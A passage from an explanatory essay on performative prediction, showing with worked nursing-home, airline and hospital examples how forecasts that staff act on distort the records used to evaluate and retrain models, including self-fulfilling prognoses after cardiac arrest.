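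Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A model fitted to records made under one set of forecasts loses accuracy when the institution switches to another set. The loss grows with the square of the forecasts' influence and with the average squared difference between the two sets. Here, a model fitted to the old records would predict 15.5 days. If the home then enforced a forecast of 20, she would stay 20 days, and the prediction would miss by 4.5 days, which is 0.9 times the 5-day difference between the forecasts.

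### Why the records cannot reveal the enforcement

An evaluator who sees a forecast of 15 days and a recorded stay of 15.5 may conclude that the model was half a day out. That is correct if nobody enforced the forecast. If λ was 0.9, the model was five days out. Rearranging the formula gives the stay without the forecast that each value of λ implies:

n = f + (y − f)/(1 − λ)

| If λ was | The patient would have stayed |
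|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 days |
| 0.5 | 16 days |
| 0.9 | 20 days |
| 0.95 | 25 days |
| 0.99 | 65 days |

All five rows fit the same record. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, which means that several explanations produce identical data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which one is right. Adding a thousand patients would not help, because each would add another unknown n.

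At λ = 1 the formula becomes y = f, so the recorded error is zero for any forecast that staff can meet, whatever the patient needed. A fully enforced forecast is *unfalsifiable* in the sense that no value of n could produce a recorded outcome that contradicts it. The forecast may still be wrong, as it was for the woman with the broken hip, but showing that would take evidence other than her recorded length of stay. In practice the problem begins before λ reaches 1. At λ = 0.95 her recorded error would be a quarter of a day, which disappears if the home rounds stays to whole days.

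Knowing more about the patients is not enough either. Suppose the home scores how much help each patient needs from 0 to 10, and the woman with the broken hip scores 10. Patients need 2 days per point, but the model forecasts 1.5. At λ = 0.9, recorded stays are 1.55 days per point. The records would be the same if patients needed 1.55 days per point and staff ignored the forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that if a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, nobody can recover the forecast's effect from such records without further assumptions, even if the records include every patient's features, forecast and outcome. The evaluator never sees two similar patients with different forecasts, so they can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the patient's condition.

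Evaluators can work out λ and n by comparing outcomes for similar patients who received different forecasts for reasons unrelated to their needs. Suppose two patients both score 10, and chance gives one a forecast of 15 days and the other 17. At λ = 0.9, they stay 15.5 and 17.3 days. The 2-day difference in forecasts has produced a 1.8-day difference in stays, so λ is 1.8/2 = 0.9, and the formula then gives n = 20 for both. Hiding some forecasts from staff would reveal n directly. A therapist's daily notes on when each patient could first walk to the bathroom might also reveal it, if the therapist did not know the forecast.

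Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two situations in which a model that never randomizes leaves usable evidence:

- **The forecast follows a more complicated pattern than need does.** Suppose the evaluator knows that need rises in a straight line with the score, but the model's forecast is 0.15 times the score squared. Any curve in the recorded stays must then come from the forecast. If the curved part of the stays is 0.135 times the score squared, λ is 0.135/0.15 = 0.9.
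- **The forecast jumps at a cut-off.** Suppose the model gives only two forecasts, 14 days for scores below 6 and 21 days for the rest, and the home records scores to several decimal places. Patients just either side of the cut-off have almost the same needs. If their recorded stays differ by 6.3 days, λ is 6.3/7 = 0.9.

Both methods rely on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. The relationship might not follow a straight line, and a jump at the cut-off shows the forecast's effect only on patients near the cut-off, unless the effect is the same for everyone.

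To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added simulated forecast effects to US Census income data, then trained a second model to predict outcomes from both people's features and the forecasts they had received. If the forecasts were randomized, complicated or had cut-offs, the second model still predicted well after a new forecasting model replaced the old one. If none of these conditions held, including the old forecasts as inputs made its predictions worse. This method requires institutions to have stored each forecast as staff saw it, and many have not.

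### Retraining when staff pull stays both ways

Institutions usually retrain a model periodically on recent data. Under enforcement, the new model learns from the recorded stay, y, when it should learn n.

Suppose that each new group of patients has the same needs as the last, that staff lengthen stays to match the forecast as readily as they shorten them, and that the model learns the average recorded stay for each kind of patient. For patients like the woman with the broken hip, the next forecast is then the last recorded stay, (1 − λ)n + λf. The gap between this new forecast and n is λ(n − f), so each round of retraining multiplies the gap by λ. At λ = 0.9 a forecast that starts at 15 days creeps toward 20:

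| Rounds of retraining | Forecast | Recorded stay | Recorded error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.95 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Retraining does correct the model, but slowly. At λ = 0.9, it takes about seven rounds to halve the real error, or seven years if the home retrains annually. At λ = 0.99, it would take 69 rounds. At λ = 0.5, the error falls below one day after three rounds. Because the recorded error never exceeds half a day at λ = 0.9, the accuracy figures would give the home no reason to speed up the correction.

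At λ = 1 the correction never starts. Every recorded stay equals the forecast, so the next model learns the same forecast again.

### Retraining when payment only cuts stays short

An insurer can end a stay that outlasts the forecast by stopping payment, but this doesn't keep a patient who is ready to leave on day 12 in bed until day 15 to match a 15-day forecast. If the insurer fully enforces the forecast this way, the recorded stay is the smaller of n and f.

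Suppose three patients need 12, 20 and 30 days, an average of 20.7. The model cannot distinguish between them and forecasts 15 days for each. Their recorded stays are 12, 15 and 15 days, which average 14. The retrained model therefore forecasts 14 days, the next group stays 12, 14 and 14, and the average drops to 13.3, then to 12.9 after another round. The forecast keeps falling toward 12, the shortest stay anyone needs.

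| Forecast | Recorded stays | Average recorded error | Average real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12, 15, 15 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 12, 14, 14 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 13.3 | 12, 13.3, 13.3 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| 12.9 | 12, 12.9, 12.9 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

The model looks better every year while it gets worse, because enforcement erases only one kind of error. When a forecast is too short, staff shorten the stay to match it, so the only errors left in the data are forecasts that were too long, where the patient left earlier than predicted. An analyst looking at the first row would find one forecast that was three days too long and none that was too short, and would conclude that the model should forecast shorter stays.

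Weaker enforcement does not remove this bias. If staff close 90% of the gap for patients who would overrun, and leave the others alone, the forecast settles at about 14.2 days, still more than six days below the average need. The recorded errors then average exactly zero, so a check for average bias would miss it. If staff had enforced the forecast equally strongly in both directions, it would eventually have recovered.

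An analyst could partly correct for this by treating a stay that ended on the forecast day as the minimum the patient needed. The data would then show that one patient needed 12 days and two needed at least 15, which is enough to stop the forecast from falling. But the analyst would have to know which stays the insurer had cut short, and the length of a stay doesn't show that. The analyst also wouldn't know whether the two patients with 15-day stays needed 16 days or 60.

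Airlines have a documented version of this drift. They hold back some seats for passengers who will pay the full fare, and they often decide how many from past full-fare sales. But when cheap seats are available, flexible passengers buy those instead. Full-fare sales fall, the airline concludes that full-fare demand is low, and it holds back fewer seats on the next flight, which leaves more cheap seats. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulates a flight with 100 seats where the cheap fare was 70% of the full one. The best policy was to hold back 95 seats. An airline that used the wrong model of demand and never updated it would have held back 70. Ten simulated airlines that started by holding back 100 and kept updating from their own sales all drifted to the worst possible number of seats to hold back.

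Unlike the nursing home case, the airline case has no manager holding staff to a forecast. The drift needs only a decision that limits what the data can record and an analyst who treats the limited data as a measure of demand. Updating the faulty model from data did more harm there than leaving it alone. nH Predict could drift in the same way if its database includes stays that its own forecasts cut short.

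### The general theory of retraining

The nursing-home formulas are a simple case of a theory that covers models with any number of inputs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues started the machine-learning research on this subject with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ (theta) for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution deploys the model with those parameters. They call D the *distribution map*. Ordinary machine learning assumes D(θ) is the same for every θ. In the nursing home, θ is just the forecast f, and D(f) is the collection of recorded stays that results from it.

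Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single model if

ε < γ/β

Each symbol has a simple value in the example where staff both shorten and lengthen stays. If the loss for one patient is half the squared error, ½(y − f)², then its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises, is f − y.

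| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε (epsilon), the *sensitivity* | The most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit | λ, because a forecast one day longer makes each recorded stay λ days longer |
| β (beta), the *smoothness* | The most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit | 1, because adding a day to y changes f − y by one |
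| γ (gamma), the *strong convexity* | The least that the slope of the loss must change when the parameters move by one unit | 1, because adding a day to f changes f − y by one |

The theory measures how much the data change by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the records would have to move to turn one data set into the other. With these values, the condition ε < γ/β becomes λ < 1, consistent with the earlier arithmetic.

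Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof in their survey. Suppose two versions of a model differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The best parameters are where the average slope is zero, and because the slope changes by at least γ per unit, the two retrained models can differ by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two versions closer together, so they all converge to the same model. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. In the nursing home this factor is λ^k, which is the shrinking gap in the table of retraining rounds.

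Retraining may not settle if the condition doesn't hold. Suppose staff are so anxious to meet the target that they overshoot it and discharge the woman with the broken hip on day 14.5. That corresponds to λ = 1.1, outside the usual range, and the real error then grows by 10% each round. Cut-offs can make the forecasts cycle instead. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, so a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between forecasting 0 and 1 indefinitely.

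When retraining settles, it has reached a *performatively stable* model, one that would not change if retrained on the data its own deployment produced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues contrast this with a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest possible *performative risk*, their term for a model's loss on the data its own deployment produces.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose 70% of frail patients and 30% of fitter ones would stay more than 20 days if the model gave everyone a forecast of 50%. Each percentage point by which a forecast departs from 50% moves the actual rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable model forecasts 75% for frail patients and 25% for fitter ones, and both forecasts come true. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, and the actual rates are about 77% and 23%.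 Its forecasts are too extreme, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because they push the rates further from 50%, where outcomes are easier to predict. Lowering error by changing outcomes, instead of by predicting them better, is called steering.

### Why stability is no evidence of quality

An institution can easily check for stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether it gets the same model back. It might then cite as validation that it has retrained the model three years in a row with barely any change.

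Such a report would be of very little use, because with full enforcement every model whose forecasts staff can meet passes the check. At λ = 0.9, the first round of retraining moves the forecast for the woman with the broken hip by only half a day, although that forecast is five days off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it.

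The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. For the insurer that only cuts stays short, raising a forecast of 12 days or more by one day lengthens at most two of the three recorded stays, so ε is 2/3. Since β and γ are both 1, the theorem's condition holds and retraining converges to 12 days, almost nine days below the average need. Every forecast shorter than 12 days is also stable. If the insurer began with 5 days, all three patients would leave on day 5 and the model would never change. The 5-day forecast would also be performatively optimal, because its error would be zero and no model can have a lower one.

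Neither definition includes the outcome without the forecast. When staff both shorten and lengthen stays toward the forecast, with λ below 1, the stable forecast equals n, but an evaluator would have to know how staff respond before relying on that.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how bad a stable model can be even when its calibration is nearly perfect. In its example, the model uses no information about individuals and gives everyone the same probability p of an outcome. If p is at most 50%, the outcome happens one percentage point more often than forecast, and if p is above 50%, one point less often, so no single value of p is accurate. But a model that randomly forecasts either 50% or slightly above 50% is right on average, since the outcome occurs half the time. It passes every calibration test that does not depend on distinguishing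 between those two nearly identical forecasts.

This model has no more information than a coin toss. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting. A forecast of 0% would make the outcome happen only 1% of the time and have an error of 0.01. The lower error doesn't make 0% a better forecast for patients. If the outcome is a long stay, enforcing that forecast would nearly eliminate long stays, and the calculation doesn't measure whether any patients still needed one.

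### What papers from 2025 and 2026 change

The original theorem requires that the loss be strongly convex and smooth, and that the model's effect on the data be weak enough. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge if any of these three conditions fails. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, by Farina and Perdomo (2026), calls the limits on the model's influence "patently false in practice". Institutions that act on thresholds violate these limits and the fixed-point theorem's continuity requirement.

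Those limits are also hard to avoid if the institution insists on a single model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a stable model can become intractable when εβ/γ is slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably can't be done efficiently. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) introduces a new definition of sensitivity under which the developer can ensure convergence by choosing a suitable setting in the model.

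Several results avoid the restriction by using more than one model. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always make calibrated, stable forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, however abruptly people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this to forecasts that also change people's features. The institution runs a *no-regret* algorithm, then picks one of the resulting models at random for each case. Over time, the average loss of such an algorithm comes to match or beat that of the best single model in hindsight. In the example where retraining flips between 0 and 1, a stable mixture forecasts exactly one half in half of the cases and slightly more in the rest. Half of the outcomes are then ones and half are zeros, and no single forecast would fit them better.

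The number of models matters because an institution may be able to deploy only a few each year. The method in the September 2026 paper by the same two researchers needs far fewer deployments than their earlier one. The number grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, rather than as a power of the precision. The paper also shows that, if the older assumptions hold, averaging the models in the mixture produces a single stable model, even when εβ/γ is exactly 1. In the nursing home, εβ/γ equals 1 under full enforcement, where every forecast is already stable and finding a stable one is of no use. Because these papers make stability much easier to reach, an evaluator has even less reason to be impressed by it.

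*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) drops a different assumption, that only the model changes the data. In its framework, a share α of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect and that can change over time. Suppose a nursing home's patients grow frailer, and their needs rise by half a day between rounds of retraining. Without enforcement, the model is always half a day behind. At λ = 0.9, the real error settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 days, because each retraining corrects only a tenth of the error. The recorded error is a tenth of the real error, or half a day. This is the same as without enforcement, so the accuracy figures don't show that the model has fallen further behind.

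Lee and Zrnic show that if a share α of the data is unaffected by the forecasts, the factor that multiplies the error at each round falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose needs are constant again and a fifth of the training data comes from similar patients whose forecasts nobody saw. At λ = 0.9 the factor drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and ten rounds of retraining reduce a five-day error to about 0.2 days instead of 1.7. Even if the other forecasts were fully enforced, the error would fall to about half a day.

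An institution may also test a model in one place before using it everywhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model's accuracy in a sample carries over to a whole population when predictions affect the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. In a milder case, pilot homes enforce the forecast at λ = 0.9 and other homes ignore it, so an error of half a day in the pilot becomes five days after the roll-out.

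Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how large the difference can be, though they still assume that outcomes respond smoothly. They applied these limits to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, using the example of a job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The guarantee about the model's accuracy elsewhere weakened as more people were sent to training because of the predictions. The calculation uses the share of people in the sample whom the predictions affected. A job centre can count the people it sent to training, but a nursing home cannot tell from its records which patients would have left on another day.

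## Reading a change in accuracy after a medical model is deployed

Nursing-home staff who push the length of a stay toward the forecast make the model look more accurate. Doctors respond to forecasts in more varied ways. Some treat a patient because the forecast is bad, and others withhold treatment for the same reason. A model's accuracy may therefore rise, fall or hold steady once a hospital starts using it, and none of these results shows whether the model helps patients.

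### When discrimination improves because care got worse

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow ones do, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

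Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast ones:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-tumour patients get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours (100 patients) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast tumours (100 patients) | 40 | 20 |
| **AUC of the model** | **0.60** | **0.71** |

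Under the old policy, 100 patients survive and 100 die, which gives 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one non-survivor. In 3,600 pairs, the survivor has the slow tumour and the other patient has the fast one, as the model predicts. In another 4,800, both patients have the same kind of tumour, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400)/10,000 = 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 patients survive and 120 die, which gives 9,600 pairs, of which 4,800 are in the right order and 4,000 are ties. The AUC rises to (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or about 0.71. A monitoring report would therefore show a clear improvement even though 20 more patients died.

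van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than they were under the earlier treatment policy. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. That definition concerns only the ranking. The centre's model, fitted to the old records, forecasts 40% survival for fast tumours, and the new rate of 20% is further from that number. By the usual meaning of the term, the probability forecast has not fulfilled itself, but the ranking has become more accurate.

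Their main result, proved for a deliberately simple setting, is that a model can easily be both harmful and self-fulfilling. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, here fast or slow growth. The earlier policy ignored that feature and treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. The mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers any group's chance of the predicted outcome. So if the outcome is survival and a hospital takes an effective treatment away from patients with poor forecasts, those patients do worse and the AUC rises.

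The proof does not depend on the model's AUC on historical data, so the new policy could do harm even if the hospital had validated the model on its own records and those of five other hospitals.

In the same setting, an evaluator can work out whether deployment did harm from three facts: whether the predicted outcome is desirable, which patients doctors treated before deployment, and whether the AUC rose or fell afterward.

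| Predicted outcome and new policy | Treated before | If AUC rose | If AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, such as survival; treat patients likely to have it | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Wanted, such as survival; treat patients likely to have it | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Unwanted, such as a heart attack; treat patients likely to have it | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Unwanted, such as a heart attack; treat patients likely to have it | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

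The table works because only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens, either because the group with the better prognosis has improved or because the other has got worse. An evaluator who knows whom doctors treated before deployment can tell which group changed. At the cancer centre, treatment changed only for patients with fast-growing tumours, so a wider gap must mean that more of them died.

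In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the harmful cases appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

But real hospitals seldom treated everyone or no one, and the table can fail when they did neither. Suppose doctors used to give a preventive drug to a random half of patients and now give it to every high-risk patient and no one else. The high-risk and low-risk groups are the same size, and without the drug 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would fall ill. If the drug halves everyone's risk, the illness rate drops from 30% to 20% in the high-risk group and rises from 7.5% to 10% in the low-risk group. Fewer people fall ill overall, and the AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.60. If the drug works only for low-risk patients, the high-risk rate stays at 40% while the low-risk rate still rises from 7.5% to 10%. More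 people fall ill overall, and the AUC also falls, from 0.72 to 0.70.

van Amsterdam and colleagues themselves advise against using the table to evaluate new models. They offer it as a way to find out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without proper testing. For new models they prefer an experiment that gives some caregivers access to the forecasts and not others.

### What calibration can and cannot show

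Checking calibration, by comparing forecasts with outcomes for each kind of tumour, would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre. The model forecasts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones, but after deployment the actual rates are 60% and 20%, a 20-point error for the patients who lost their treatment.

A second theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues generalizes this. If a model is well calibrated on the historical data and stays well calibrated after deployment, its use has not changed any group's outcomes. The change in a group's outcome rate equals the change in the share of the group treated, multiplied by the effect of the treatment on that group. If the same forecast matches the group's outcome rate before and after deployment, that product is zero. So either doctors treat the same share of the group as before, or the treatment has no effect on that group.

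The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, although it might still help a hospital plan its beds or a family prepare. The theorem gives evaluators a reason to question stable calibration, which is usually taken as a sign of quality. If a hospital bought a model to change care and its calibration has not changed in two years, doctors may be ignoring it, or the treatment it prompts may not work.

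The theorem requires good calibration both before and after deployment. Suppose a poor model had forecast 20% survival for patients with fast tumours from the start, when 40% of those given radiotherapy survived. The centre acts on the forecast and withdraws radiotherapy from these patients, and 20% survive. The model is then perfectly calibrated on all the data collected since deployment, and only the older records would reveal the mistake. Retraining can also hide the harm. A model refitted to the new records would forecast 60% and 20%, match the outcomes exactly and keep patients with fast tumours off treatment, which makes it performatively stable.

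When a model uses more than one feature, errors for different groups can also cancel out. For example, suppose two groups of equal size both have forecast survival of 40%. Stopping treatment lowers survival to 30% in one group and raises it to 50% in the other, where side effects had outweighed the benefit. The average is still 40%, so a calibration plot would not reveal either error. An evaluator who has reason to think a treatment affects some patients differently should check those patients separately.

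When calibration drifts, the model's influence is only one possible cause. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists others, including an ageing population, new treatments, and changes in how hospitals measure and record data. The direction of the drift shows whether patients did better or worse than forecast, but not why. Comparing them with patients whose treatment the model could not have changed can help narrow down the cause. For example, if survival stays at 60% for slow tumours and drops only for fast ones, a general decline in patients' health is unlikely to be the reason.

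### Warning systems that look worse because they work

A useful model can also appear to fail. Suppose a hospital's warning system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without intervention, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 50 of the other 900. Nurses check on the flagged patients early and prevent 40 of their 50 deteriorations.

| | If nobody responds to the warnings | After staff prevent 40 deteriorations |
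|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 50 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorations that the system flagged | 50% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The system now appears to predict barely better than chance. If the nurses had prevented all 50 deteriorations, its AUC would have been 0.45, which is worse than chance. Nine out of ten alerts appear to be false alarms. A manager who looked only at these figures might switch the system off, and 40 more patients would then deteriorate.

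Lenert, Matheny and Walsh brought the problem to the attention of medical informatics in 2019 with a paper warning that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) extended the point to systems that predate machine learning, the simple warning scores based on vital signs that hospitals already have. When a score prompts treatment that saves a patient, the records show a patient who did not deteriorate, and a developer who tests a new model on those records will count the old score's warning as an error. The new model can therefore outperform the old score by better identifying patients whom nobody could save.

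Logan Ellis and colleagues used data from King's College Hospital in London to compare haemoglobin, which can reveal treatable bleeding, with age as predictors of death within 24 hours. Age predicted death far better than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. They argue that doctors act on low haemoglobin and so prevent the deaths it would have predicted. The comparison doesn't prove this, because haemoglobin might be a poor predictor of death within a day even if nobody treated anaemia. But it does support their practical point that a hospital shouldn't redirect a doctor from an anaemic patient to the oldest person on the ward just because age predicts death better.

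The paradox can also be used to excuse a bad model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC like this may mean that a model transfers badly to new hospitals, or that its use has prevented the outcomes it predicted. To tell these two explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know what staff did after each alert and whether it worked.

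Evidence that staff respond to alerts does not show that patients benefit either. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. Doctors changed what they did in both trials, but patients did no better overall. At non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts.

#### Monitoring and updating

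Scoring a warning system only on patients whom staff did not treat is a simple way to exclude outcomes that its warnings changed, but staff leave few high-risk patients untreated, and those few are unlikely to be typical. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a statistical alarm for calibration that accounts for treatment, and used simulations to study how trusting a model too much can delay the discovery that it has got worse.

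*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how extra treatment prompted by an unchanged model distorts its measured accuracy. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of adverse outcomes that the model appeared to catch was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low.

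They also derived a correction that gives the share of alerts that would have been correct if nobody had responded. It divides the percentage-point fall the system caused in the overall rate of deterioration by the share of patients flagged, then adds the result to the rate observed among flagged patients. In the invented hospital, the overall rate fell from 10% to 6%, the system flagged a tenth of patients, and 10% of those flagged deteriorated, so the corrected figure is 10% + 4%/0.1 = 50%, which is right. A real hospital would have to estimate the fall, because it can't observe what the overall rate would have been without the system. That requires knowing how well the treatment works and recording every reason why doctors gave it. The method also assumes that the system influences staff only through its alerts.

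If that last assumption holds, patients who were not flagged deteriorate at the same rate whether or not the system is running (50 in 900 in both columns of the table), so that rate needs no correction. A rise in it would be a warning sign, although the cause could be either a worse model or sicker patients.

Updating the model on the new records, a common response to falling accuracy, can undo the benefit. The updated model would predict a 10% risk for patients like those it used to flag. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, alerts for these patients stop, and the number who deteriorate returns to 50 in the next 100. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as updating away useful signals. The damage can spread to other models. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports simulations based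 on 130,000 critical-care admissions, and warns that a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also distorts the records someone might later use to build a model that predicts death.

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency ask for monitoring after deployment, but their guidance still concentrates on predictive performance.

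### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

In intensive care, a forecast can be completely self-fulfilling. Many patients whose hearts are restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. Doctors estimate the damage to the brain from reflexes, scans, blood tests and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

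*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imaginary patient, Hans, 62, who dies this way. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes between patients like Hans who would have recovered and those who would have died anyway, for whom the prognosis changed only how they died. As in the nursing home, the records contain the same entry for both.

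Doctors usually make these forecasts themselves. But a model trained on the records would learn that the patients doctors gave up on died, and it would appear accurate because it agreed with the doctors.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many of these patients could have recovered. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed 1,431 deaths at a single US centre between 2010 and 2022. Three or four specialists reviewed each case, and each separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

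| Chance of recovery with continued treatment | At least one specialist thought it was this high | All the specialists thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% figure is not the share of patients who died needlessly, because 99 out of 100 patients with a 1% chance would still have died or never woken. If every patient had only the lowest chance in the table on which all the specialists agreed, about six of the 1,431 would have recovered. That is a very cautious minimum, because it ignores cases where only some of the specialists saw a chance. The total also includes 564 patients who died of organ failure or another arrest. The researchers counted them because doctors may have held back treatments such as kidney support.

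The specialists' judgement is also open to doubt. When Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without disclosing the outcome, the specialists rated each one's chance of recovery above 25%. But the specialists knew that the other patients had died, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where poor prognoses are rarely tested.

Patients whose treatment continued provide more direct evidence. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after their cardiac arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability.

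Early tests had suggested a poor outcome for some of these 33 patients. In the first week, 5 of the 29 with a test result had no pupil or corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had an EEG pattern that guidelines treat as a sign of poor outcome. When doctors relied on the latest test within 14 days, the numbers fell to 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. Of the 16 patients who had at least two bad signs by then, none had a good outcome, but with so few patients, the true rate of good outcomes could statistically still be as high as 20%.

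Larger studies had similar results. Goetze and colleagues cite a South Korean registry and the Italian ProNeCA study, both from settings where doctors rarely or never withdraw life support. In both, no patient with any recommended pair of bad signs had a good outcome. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports on patients who left one hospital in a coma or unresponsive after doctors had continued life support despite poor findings. None made an unexpected late recovery. This is good evidence that careful prognosis based on several tests is not merely self-fulfilling, but it is not conclusive. As Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who expect a patient to die may treat less intensively even where they cannot withdraw support.

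Goetze and colleagues also compared their patients with 39 whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. The excluded patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. This makes it less likely that doctors withdrew treatment from many patients who would have recovered. But the exclusions also removed the patients who were best suited to testing whether the worst results reliably predict a poor outcome. Among the excluded patients, 48% had no response in the cortex when doctors stimulated a nerve in the arm, compared with 3 of the 61 tested patients (5%) who stayed in the study.

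The reassuring results concern patients with two bad signs, often after two weeks, but many decisions are made earlier or with less evidence. When doctors at Elmer's centre withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, they did so a median of 76 hours after the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who recovered there took more than 91 hours to wake up. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study from Germany, found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate. The Korean and Italian findings don't justify these earlier or less certain decisions. Some researchers now try to prevent the earliest ones. Under the STEPCARE trial's protocol, described in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, doctors should not withdraw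 life support on neurological grounds alone in the first 72 hours.

Anyone training a model on such records must decide how to treat the uncertain deaths. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But dropping those patients altogether would exclude many of the sickest, and the model may not apply to the people for whom doctors most want a forecast. Counting every uncertain death as a failure assumes that no prognosis was wrong. Counting each one as a possible recovery would raise the share of good outcomes at Elmer's centre from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to guide any decision about a patient.

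## Checking who records the outcome: crime forecasts for places

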